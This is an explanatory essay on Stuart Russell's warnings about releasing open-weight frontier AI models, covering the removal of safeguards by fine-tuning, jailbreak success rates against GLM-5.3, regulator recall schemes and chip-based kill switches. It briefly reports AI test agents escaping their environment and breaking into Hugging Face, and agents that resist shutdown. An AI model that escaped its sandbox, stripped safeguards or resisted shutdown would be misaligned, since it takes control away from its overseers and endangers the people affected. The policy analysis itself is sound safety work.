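# Stuart Russell's Views on Releasing Open-Weight Frontier AI Models

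## What an open-weight release is, and where Russell starts from

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the best-known researchers to argue that humans could lose control of AI. Since 2023 he has also warned against publishing the weights of the most powerful AI models, which are the files needed to run them. He argues that once the weights are public, nobody can recall them and anyone can remove the developer's protections. Meta, its then chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and many other companies and researchers have defended open release. Russell has said fairly little about open weights directly, mostly in brief remarks, so it helps to know what a release involves and what he asks of AI developers in general.

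### Weights, and what it means to open them

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside that function, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the predictions. A frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, may have trillions of weights. Training can cost a company many millions of dollars, but copying the finished files costs almost nothing.

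A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on its developer's servers. People use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, but they never hold the weights. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that outsiders can study how the model was made and try to reproduce it. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, meets that standard, but Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi do not.

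Public debate mostly ignores this distinction, and Russell often says "open source" when he means open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls the common practice "open distribution". Users can run the model but cannot see what went into it. The weights are what matter for Russell's argument, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model with or without the data.

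### What a developer gives up

Every request to a hosted model passes through computers that the developer controls, so the developer can monitor how people use the model and close an account that, say, keeps asking about nerve agents. It can also replace the model overnight with a corrected version for every user, or withdraw it altogether. In 2026, an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models fully offline, as Stanford HAI recounts. Landay takes the episode as a warning about hosted AI, because paying users lost access over a trade dispute. It also shows that a hosted model can be withdrawn from everyone. A similar order against an open-weight model could stop the developer from distributing it and could make websites delete their copies, but people could still run the copies on their own machines.

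A licence does not restore much of this control. Some licences, such as MIT and Apache, allow almost any use. Others set conditions. Llama's licence comes with an acceptable-use policy, and Google's terms for its early Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use remotely. Lambert notes that courts have yet to test many of these terms. At best, the terms give the developer grounds to sue a violator it can identify.

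The contrast is less sharp in practice. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each. Running it takes a cluster of specialised chips, so many users will rent access from a company that hosts it. That company can monitor and block users as the original developer could. But the host does not have to do this, and a determined user can instead rent the machines and run the model themselves.

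Safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests, come in two forms, and releasing the weights affects them differently. Developers train some safeguards into the weights by showing the model, after its main training, many examples of requests it should decline. The tendency to refuse is then stored in the same numbers as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry. Other safeguards are separate programs, called filters, that check the user's request or the model's answer and block anything that looks dangerous. A hosted model can have both kinds, while the downloaded weights contain only the trained refusals. The developer may also publish a filter, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it.

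Fine-tuning can also change the refusals trained into a model. It means training a finished model further on a modest number of new examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning is an everyday tool and a large part of the appeal of open weights. A hospital can adapt a model to its own records, or a broadcaster can adapt one to a minority language. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counted more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen alone in its autumn 2026 report, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). But if the new examples show the model complying with harmful requests, it learns to comply. Some developers of hosted models also sell fine-tuning, but they can inspect customers' examples and test the resulting model.

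### Russell's general position

Russell wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig, and he co-founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. He mainly objects to how the field has defined its goal. Under what *Safe AI* (Russell, 2023) calls the "standard model", a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Somebody has to specify those objectives, and a capable machine will pursue them even if they aren't what that person wanted. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. He would rather build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences and which remain uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine has reason to ask people what they want,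 defer to them and accept correction.

In a 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, Russell and three Berkeley colleagues worked out when a machine has reason to let a human switch it off. Suppose a machine is considering an action whose value to a human is U, and it does not know U. If it acts, it can expect E[U], the average over the values it thinks possible. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. It can also propose the action and let the human decide. A human who judges well will allow the action when U is positive and press the switch when U is negative, so the machine can expect E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than either alternative, so the machine has reason to leave the switch in human hands. The advantage disappears if the machine is already certain whether U is positive, and it shrinks if the human judges badly. The argument also depends on who the human is, and every downloaded copy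 of a model has its own operator, whose preferences may include harming other people.

Developers today instead train frontier models to imitate human text. In *AI Regulation*, his opening statement to a US Senate hearing in July 2023, Russell said that "we don't even know what their objectives are". He thought the models had probably absorbed human goals in the process. He has not become more hopeful about specifying the right objectives in advance. In October 2026, he said that machines perfectly aligned with people were an unattainable aim. This was after OpenAI decided not to release a model it had planned to call GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model's goals might not match human interests. Russell also regretted introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026).

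Russell argues that if developers do not know what their systems are pursuing, they should have to show that a system is safe before they release it. He usually compares this with aviation. In September 2026 he objected to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow frontier development so that safety research could keep up. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports his reply that a new aircraft enters service only after it has passed every test and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He compared the alternative to Boeing launching a new plane every year and hoping there would be time to finish the tests. Similarly, a drug company has to bring its trial results to the regulator before it can sell the drug, and a nuclear reactor's operator has to make its safety case before it gets a licence.

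This demand applies to hosted models as much as to open ones. "We're just releasing these systems onto hundreds of millions of unsuspecting people," Russell complained on a World Economic Forum podcast, and that description also fits a chatbot on a company's own website. But if the proof of safety turns out to be wrong, a developer can take a hosted model offline, much as regulators can ground an aircraft, while a published model stays in circulation with its fault. A rule that requires proof of safety before release therefore places a greater burden on open-weight models, even if it doesn't mention them.

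The weakness of Russell's standard is that no one yet knows how to produce such a proof for a large language model. Aircraft engineers can list most of the ways a wing fails, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test. Read strictly, the standard would keep every current frontier model off the market, whether hosted or open. Russell seems willing to accept much of that. In the Senate he anticipated the complaint that preventing harmful behaviour is too hard and answered that "this is no excuse". He also said that provably safe AI would come "eventually" and asked for ordinary regulation until then. His own research aims at such a proof. He told Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that his fellowship there explores general-purpose AI that is "well-founded, interpretable, and provably safe".

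### Meta's releases of 2023

Open weights became a political question because of Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models released in February 2023. Meta let only approved researchers download the models, but the weights leaked in March, and people could then get them without approval. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to question the release. VentureBeat reported that they worried about spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and called the distribution "unrestrained and permissive".

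Several researchers thought the alarm was excessive. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI lab, told VentureBeat that the largest LLaMA model had about 60 billion parameters, compared with roughly 175 to 512 billion for the biggest models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He accepted that people could use the model for spam or disinformation, but given its size, he did not consider the release an unacceptable risk. He added that a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had just published a better model, so holding LLaMA back would have changed little.

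Meta went further on 18 July, when it made the next version, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use. Confino (2023) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* that Meta said outside developers would find and fix problems faster. Before the launch, outside testers had tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and the terms of use prohibited crime and warfare. In March, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is "just not wise". Russell testified to the Senate a week after the Llama 2 release.

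### The gap in late 2026

Manning's reassurance rested on open models being much weaker than the best hosted ones, but the gap is now a matter of months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag on an index designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, he found the first date on which a publicly available hosted model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, was in the lead with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a stronger open model appears.

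Other measurements give similar figures. Hugging Face's autumn report puts the lag at two to five months, according to 凤凰网, and Mozilla put it at about four in September. But the lag varies considerably by task. On a software engineering test that 凤凰网 cites from the Hugging Face report, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, each solved 69% of the tasks, against 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the top model. On a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, while most open models scored below 10%.

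Cybersecurity, which matters more for Russell's worries about misuse, lies somewhere in between. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported in October that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model in this field, scored about as well as the best hosted models had six to seven months earlier. They caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after their comparison. All these figures leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released, so the gap to the true frontier is probably larger.

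Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the main developers are Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to an earlier Hugging Face report described in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). The strongest American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison was Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. It trailed the best hosted models by about six months.

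## Russell's warnings about misuse, from the Senate in 2023 to November 2026

Russell discussed open weights in the last minutes of the Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, where he testified alongside Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell spoke last and briefly, and began by endorsing what the other two had said.

### The exchange at the hearing

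In the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Blumenthal called open source "a complicated issue". He thought it could be an extraordinary resource, but he knew of a group that had built a version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make sexual images of people without their consent.

Bengio answered first. He had advocated open source for his whole career and thought only a tiny minority of open code could be dangerous. He said publishing that minority meant "opening the door to all the bad actors", who would need less expertise as the models improved and would not need huge amounts of computing power. He wanted the government to define which systems count as dangerous and to keep revising the definition. He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who had asked whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs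 if bombs were software.

Amodei pointed out that a company can no longer monitor or change a model after releasing it. He still thought the benefits of small and medium-sized models might outweigh their risks, and he called the risks of the open models released so far "relatively limited". But he worried about what larger models would be able to do in two or three years, especially in biology. He said there might be ways to publish a model that make its guardrails harder to circumvent, and he suggested that the senators challenge advocates of open release to find them.

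Russell said he agreed with everything the other witnesses had said, which would include Amodei's view that the risks were still limited. On provenance, he added that it should be possible to trace a harmful output to the model that produced it, and then to find out where that model came from. On liability, he imagined a company that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets to a customer who buys several pounds and makes a bomb. Even if the company had printed a warning against using more than three ounces in one place, nobody would say that this absolved it. Russell admitted that it was not completely clear where the liability should lie, but he thought the open-source community had to start considering whether it should be liable for publishing things that are "ripe for misuse".

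The two points are connected, because a victim cannot sue a model's maker if nobody can identify the model. Open weights make tracing harder, because the operator of a hosted model can record what it produced and for whom, while someone running a downloaded copy need not keep records. A developer can supply software that hides a statistical watermark in the model's text, but the person running the model can leave that software out.

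### Where the uranium comparison fits

The comparison is strongest against the idea that terms of use are enough. A licence that forbids crime and warfare is about as effective as the warning on the packet. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence explicitly prohibited military use.

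The uranium comparison is less apt as a description of the product. Enriched uranium has no household use, so shoppers lose nothing when supermarkets can't sell it. People use the same language model to write software and translate letters, and sometimes to plan fraud. Ammonium nitrate might be a closer match, since farmers use it as fertilizer and terrorists have made bombs from it. The European Union bars the general public from buying it in concentrated form but still lets farmers buy it. This kind of rule works because each sack has to come from a seller who can check the buyer. With model weights, only the first download has to come from the developer, and anyone can copy the files after that.

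A model's contribution to the harm may also be small. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, but a fraudster who can't get Llama 2 can use another model or write the emails by hand. A fair liability rule would have to account for how much the model contributed.

Liability is harder to assign when people modify a model after its release. Suppose a company publishes a model, one hobbyist strips out its refusals, another compresses it to run on a home computer, and a criminal uses that version to write malware. Three people have acted since the release, and two of them may have meant no harm, whereas in the supermarket story only the bomb-maker acts after the sale. American courts often excuse a manufacturer if somebody substantially altered the product after the sale, though less readily if the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration. Developers can certainly foresee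 that users will remove safeguards, so Russell's comparison makes a reasonable case for some liability when a developer publishes a model that would be dangerous without its refusals. The case is much weaker if the model has little capability, and by Amodei's account all the open models of 2023 were fairly weak. An American court may also have trouble collecting damages from the Chinese companies that now lead in open weights.

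### The written statement of December 2023

Russell gave a fuller, one-paragraph argument in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), for a Senate forum on 6 December 2023. He listed four kinds of risk from existing language models. They could help people make toxins and pathogens, invent convincing falsehoods, assist cyberattacks, and shift the opinions of the many people who talk to them. He wrote that open-source models "dramatically" increase all four risks because bad actors can get the models freely and it is "trivially easy" to remove the guardrails.

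"All" is too strong, because both reasons concern deliberate misuse. They apply to cyberattacks, weapons and organised disinformation, but not to a lawyer who cites a precedent that a chatbot invented. Nor do they explain why openness would worsen the risk to public opinion. Russell's concern there was that hundreds of millions of people might absorb a chatbot's point of view, which could happen just as well with one popular hosted model.

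Russell cited an estimate that a disinformation campaign like Russia's against the United States in 2016, which cost roughly $20 million, would have cost closer to $1,000 by late 2023. The estimate came from evidence that Lyric Jain, founder of the counter-disinformation company Logically, gave to a House of Lords committee in September 2023. If it is right, the saving is an effect of language models in general. Hosted models also write cheaply, and a filter may not catch a propagandist's political post because it can look just like anybody else's. With open weights, however, no company can notice a pattern of misuse and close the account. The estimate does not separate this advantage from the rest of the saving, and a cheaper campaign does not necessarily persuade more people.

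His example from biology was a study with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Russell, it showed how easily people could get detailed advice from language models on creating new pathogens, despite guardrails meant to prevent this. He was writing about language models in general, and if guardrails failed while they were still in place, the study is evidence against relying on them anywhere, including on hosted models. Russell gave no comparison with a group that had only textbooks and a search engine, so we cannot tell from his example how much the models helped.

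So the only part of his argument specific to open weights is that their guardrails are easy to remove. Since many hosted chatbots are also free, free access adds little unless the model will also do what hosted ones refuse to do.

### The marginal-risk objection

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford-led group critical of such warnings, argued in *Science* in October 2024 that policy should depend on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as search engines. They thought the evidence of such added harm was limited. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, had reached a similar view that July. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently, and it advised the government to keep monitoring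 the risks.

This answered Russell's 2023 evidence well, because neither of his figures compares open models with the alternatives. But it was not a permanent defence of open release, and the NTIA did not claim it was. The harm open models add depends on what they can do and what else is available, and both have changed.

OpenAI applied a version of the test in 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss. It delayed the release in July for more safety work, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and measured how dangerous the result was. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the company concluded gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. This was a sensible way to address Russell's second reason, because OpenAI assumed that people would remove the safeguards and tested what they could then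 do with the model.

Özcan and colleagues object that the benchmark changes with each new open model. If each one makes an attack slightly easier than the last, every release can pass the test while the total danger keeps growing. Russell's own standard, under which developers must prove that a system will never do certain unacceptable things, avoids this problem because it does not depend on what competitors have published. The OpenAI test was also voluntary and had no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

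### Models without safeguards

Research since 2023 has supported Russell's claim that people who hold a model's weights can remove its refusals with little effort or money. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use models altered in this way, counted 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only about a sixth of the altered models as breaching its content policy. Downloads averaged more than 15,000 per model, but only 8% of the models had passed 10,000, so a small number account for most of the use.

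*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) more recently counted 12,360 repositories, the pages on Hugging Face that hold a model or dataset. Of these, 3,471 held newly altered models and 8,164 held compressed copies, which need less memory to run. The rest held merged models and training datasets. The total is close to the earlier one, but the two studies searched in different ways, so the similarity does not mean that growth has stopped. The compressed copies matter more for Russell's argument than the total, because there are more than two for every altered original, and deleting the originals would leave many versions in circulation. The study also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model.

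None of this measures harm, because people want models that don't refuse for fiction, sexual role play and legitimate security testing as well as for crime. Özcan and colleagues wrote that, as of July 2025, the world had not seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against treating this as proof of safety. They also cited research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it for something else.

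No one has yet met Amodei's challenge to the advocates of open release. Researchers have tried to build models that resist tampering and to erase dangerous knowledge from the weights, which is called unlearning. According to Özcan and colleagues, critics have found that these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against people determined to get around them. Özcan and colleagues still think it is too early to dismiss the methods. In July 2026, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might resist manipulative prompts better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But CAISI added that users who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are.

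### GLM-5.3 and cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, what open models can do without their safeguards changed within a few months of 2026. In July, American and British government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involve exploiting real software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so on 20 tasks on average. The article suggested that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat.

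Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai had deliberately trained it on cybersecurity tasks, but wrote on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, that the capability "developed faster than we expected". The page attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to additional training on the same base model. A safety test of published weights therefore does not show the limit of what a well-funded group could later train them to do.

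The company held the weights back for about two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. An AI governance researcher in Beijing told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also said it would limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users, but that limit seems impossible to enforce for any function the published weights contain.

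In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete working exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers judged that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do but could also benefit defenders.

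Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains if customers think open weights are dangerous. But Fasano and colleagues also cite outside evidence of the model's abilities, a CAISI assessment from twelve days earlier that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. The comparison of safeguards is harder to interpret, because stronger refusals in GLM-5.3 would have slowed casual attackers, but a skilled group running its own copy could have removed them. The tests were also simulations, which measure what attackers could do with the model rather than what they have done.

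Even so, the marginal-risk objection is much weaker here than it was in 2024. A search engine can find an article about a software flaw, but it cannot write and test an attack. Closed models can. Anthropic had one in April, Claude Mythos Preview, but gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 therefore offers something new to an attacker whom the hosted services would turn away. The objection is strongest when a new model is compared with other open models. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, another model of equal strength would add little, which is the moving-benchmark problem again.

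Defenders get the same tools, but early access helps them only if they have time to use it. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models had arrived, so defenders had at most that long. Hosting a model doesn't guarantee safety either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own test agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

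### The warning of November 2026

In his latest warning, in November 2026, Russell told the Estonian public broadcaster ERR that within a year open-weight models could become powerful enough to pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people. According to an English summary of the interview, Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he argued that users could remove the safeguards from freely available models and use them to create biological weapons, and that nobody can contain the software after its release. He suggested locks built into computer chips as a possible remedy.

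Russell has gone much further than he did in 2023. His uranium story involved one buyer and one bomb, and the disinformation figure was about money. He now predicts a danger of mass death and gives a date for it. The large number of people matters to the argument because very few would have to act. If one person in ten million wanted to cause a pandemic, a billion users would include a hundred such people.

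But almost anyone can use a gun, while someone with instructions for a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, which a model's advice can only partly replace. Most people also cannot run the strongest open models at home, though many could rent access or use a smaller model. Taken literally, the comparison overstates how many people would be armed, even if the number who could do serious harm grows.

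The public evidence is also thinner than for cyberattacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with, but this does not establish that the answers would help a novice make a weapon. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, an assessment by experts from 30 countries, is closer to Russell's view. Özcan and colleagues cite it for a broad consensus that future models are highly likely to give significant help to motivated people of average expertise, including in creating new pathogens. Like Russell's view, this was a forecast. GLM-5.3 makes such forecasts harder to dismiss, since even its developer did not expect its hacking ability to grow so fast. Unlike a hacker, however, someone who wants to build a pathogen may have to order DNA from a company, which can check the order. Özcan and colleagues want governments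 to make this screening more rigorous, which would help against advice from any model, hosted or open.

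## Russell's proposal that every copy of a model can be recalled

Russell wants regulators to be able to order a dangerous AI system off the market, as they can with a faulty car or medicine. In 2023 he proposed a scheme for all AI systems to the Senate, and in one sentence of his December statement he extended it to open models. Ordinary software cannot ensure that every copy of an open model can be recalled, so his proposal depends on computer chips.

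### The scheme he gave the Senate

At the July hearing, Russell backed several ideas the committee had already discussed, including third-party testing, licences, a national agency and an international coordinating body. In the written version, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) proposed that governments license AI providers and register what they regulate, possibly including hardware and large training runs. He did not think this had to be onerous, noting that an American restaurant needs about ten permits to open and that some 50,000 new restaurants open every year.

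Providers would have to show that a system met specified safety criteria before releasing it. "If that's not possible, so be it," Russell wrote. But he admitted that nobody could yet write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. He therefore proposed, as a minimum, a set of red lines that developers must prove their systems will never cross. His December statement gave the examples of self-replicating, breaking into other computers, divulging classified information, and defaming real people. In July he had also mentioned helping terrorists build biological weapons. A system that crossed a red line would come off the market immediately, and its provider might pay a fine. Russell added that a system could cross none of the red lines and still do harm.

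Russell expected recall to change how companies do research. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he thought no government agency could match the roughly $10 billion a month then going to start-ups trying to build human-level AI, but that the threat of recall would direct some of that money towards safety. Suppose a regulator withdraws a chatbot for defaming someone, and the company can relaunch it only after showing that it will never do so again. A company that doesn't know why the chatbot did it can't show this and may go bankrupt in the meantime, so it has a strong reason to find out how its systems work or to build ones it understands. Russell cited nuclear power as a precedent, where the standard had risen from one major core accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 million as engineers came to understand their materials and designs.

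The argument depends on the regulator insisting that the fault never happen again. If it accepts a new filter and a promise, the company can patch the fault without understanding it. Companies would also have a reason to hide incidents, and Russell agreed that mandatory reporting had to come first. The threat of a recall is the weakest incentive for developers of open models, who may earn little directly from the weights they give away and so lose little if a regulator tells everyone to stop using them.

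Amodei supported recall for the simpler reason that some systems would pass their tests and then turn out to be unsafe. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, liked the idea too but remembered that many consumers did nothing when a company recalled a product.

### One recall, carried out twice

In December, Russell wrote that the recall of an open-source system would apply to every copy. He said this implied that copies "must be self-registering and must include regulator-activated termination code", but did not explain how either would work. In his July testimony, he had wanted providers to be able to terminate a system and any copies the system itself had made, an idea he borrowed from guidelines by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The December proposal goes further by also covering copies that people have made and letting the regulator activate the termination code.

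Suppose a company uses a model to maintain its servers, and the model breaks into another firm's network. The victim reports the break-in, and the regulator orders a recall.

If the model is hosted, the order goes to the developer and perhaps to a few cloud companies that also offer it. When they stop the service, every user loses access, without anyone having to find the users or get their cooperation. The developer can study its records of the break-in and restore the model once it has satisfied the regulator. Recall is harder if the model has also copied itself onto the victim's computers, because someone must then find that copy.

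Suppose the developer has published the weights and people have downloaded 100,000 copies. Deleting the download page stops none of them. The regulator needs to know where they are, so each copy must have contacted a registry when someone first ran it. Fine-tuned and compressed versions need their own entries, as does a copy passed to a colleague on a disk. The regulator then sends out a shutdown order, which never reaches copies on machines with no internet connection. Each copy that receives the order must check that it is genuine, since otherwise someone could shut down a hospital's model with a forged one. The copy must then stop running and block any restart.

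Suppose the order still reaches 99% of the 100,000 copies and works on all of those. A car maker would be very pleased with a 99% recall. But 1,000 copies of the model would remain, and their owners could duplicate them, so there could soon be 100,000 again.

Even 99% is optimistic, because users can remove the termination code. Weights need a separate program to load them and perform the calculations, and many such programs are free. If the developer puts the termination code in its own program, a user can load the same weights with a different one. The developer could instead train the model to stop answering when it receives a secret signal, but fine-tuning can remove that behaviour just as it can remove refusals. The weights also can't contact a registry without a program to send the message. The developer could encrypt the weights, but an ordinary computer must decrypt them into its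 memory to use them, and its owner can copy them from there.

Some legitimate users, as well as criminals, have a reason to do this. A bank may not want its software to report to a registry, and a foreign ministry may not want another country's regulator to control an off switch in its computers.

### Computers that run only approved code

Russell had already recognised this problem in his July testimony, where he called policing the spread of software "essentially impossible". The December statement refers back to a hardware proposal in that testimony. Very few companies can make advanced chips, and a criminal who can copy a model cannot build a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars. Russell therefore suggested building the check into the computer itself. Today's machines run anything they don't recognise as malicious, and he wanted machines that run nothing "unless it's known to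 be safe".

Russell described two ways for a machine to check whether a file is authorised. The simpler one is a digital signature. An authorised producer computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature before running the file. If anyone has changed even one weight, the fingerprint no longer matches and the chip won't run the file. This would stop people from running a model after removing its refusals, but it would also stop a hospital from running a version adapted to its own records until somebody had signed that version.

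The check would have to cover data as well as programs. A model's weights are just numbers to the program that runs it, so an approved program that multiplies any numbers a user supplies can run an unapproved model. Closing that gap would restrict ordinary programming, because anyone who can write and run their own code can write such a program. Russell called the switch to new machines "a huge lift for governments, industry, and users". He thought software companies could speed it up by making new versions of their products run only on those machines. That might persuade people who want the latest office software, but someone who already has a model's weights doesn't need an update to run it.

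Russell preferred proof-carrying code, a method that needs no licensing authority, in which each piece of software comes with a proof of its own safety. The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof, and the machine only has to check it, which is much quicker. In the Senate's fully footnoted copy of *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he cited George Necula's 1997 work on the technique and acknowledged that few people had adopted it.

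Such proofs work for precise properties, for example that a program never reads memory belonging to another program. Russell's red lines are harder to state precisely. Whether a sentence defames an Australian mayor depends on what the mayor has done, and no analysis of the weights can establish that. The red line against self-replication is more promising, because a developer might prove that the software around a hosted model never lets it read its own weights or open a connection to another machine. That proof would cover only the software, not the neural network. Users who download a model choose the software around it, so the developer would have to prove something about the network itself.

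Russell's testimony shows how hard it is to prove how a large network will behave. He cited work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showing that whoever trains a network can plant an undetectable backdoor and then get any output they like by supplying a specially designed input. His research group had also studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, and found that an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style. Years of strong play had not revealed the weakness. Until someone can prove more about large networks, a chip could check only signatures, and signatures require the licensing authorities that Russell hoped to avoid.

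### The chip lock and the shutdown code

According to Daily Baltic, Russell suggested in his November 2026 interview with ERR that manufacturers build an unremovable security lock into chips. He also discussed a universal shutdown mechanism for AI agents, which he considered difficult but necessary. It would need a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself.

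The lock would constrain the people who run models. A good code might stop a runaway agent that resists its owner's attempts to shut it down, but an owner who wants the agent to keep running can delete the code unless the chip enforces it.

Researchers have begun to work out how chips might do that. Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Berkeley centre Russell co-founded, suggests that each data-centre chip should stop unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. This would remove one difficulty in the 100,000-copy example, because the regulator could stop a hidden machine without reaching it, by no longer sending the message. Nitzberg told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that for now an AI kill switch is more an aspiration than a reality.

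Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) sets out a detailed design on the same principle. Each chip contains thousands of small security circuits, each controlling a simple operation that the chip needs to work. A circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authority. The authority signs a licence valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one. The circuit checks the licence and adds to an allowance, which falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip around them. Ten thousand circuits would take up only about half a percent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

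Petrie's analysis of possible attacks is a good reason to take chip locks seriously, but nobody has tested the design in a working chip. The design also switches off chips rather than models. To recall one model, the authority would have to know which chips were running it or issue licences for particular weights, an option Petrie leaves to future work. Petrie mainly wants to prevent the unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, but a recall would also have to reach much smaller systems. About twenty H100s have enough memory for Kimi K3's weights, and smaller open models run on home computers.

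Chips already in use are a more immediate problem. Petrie notes that a new chip takes years to design and manufacture, and that replacing the old ones takes longer. His earlier proposal was quicker because it used security features that chips already have, but he concedes that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it. Russell warned in November about models that could arrive within a year, so a lock that first appears in new chips years from now would not stop them.

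Attackers could also target a central switch. Someone who stole the signing keys could approve any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy of the keys could permanently disable all the chips. Petrie would keep backups in several places, use different keys for different batches of chips, and require several independent parties to approve each licence. These measures protect better against theft than against a government that controls enough of those parties. The export-control order that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline shows how a government might use this power. With locked chips, a similar order could also disable copies running in other countries.

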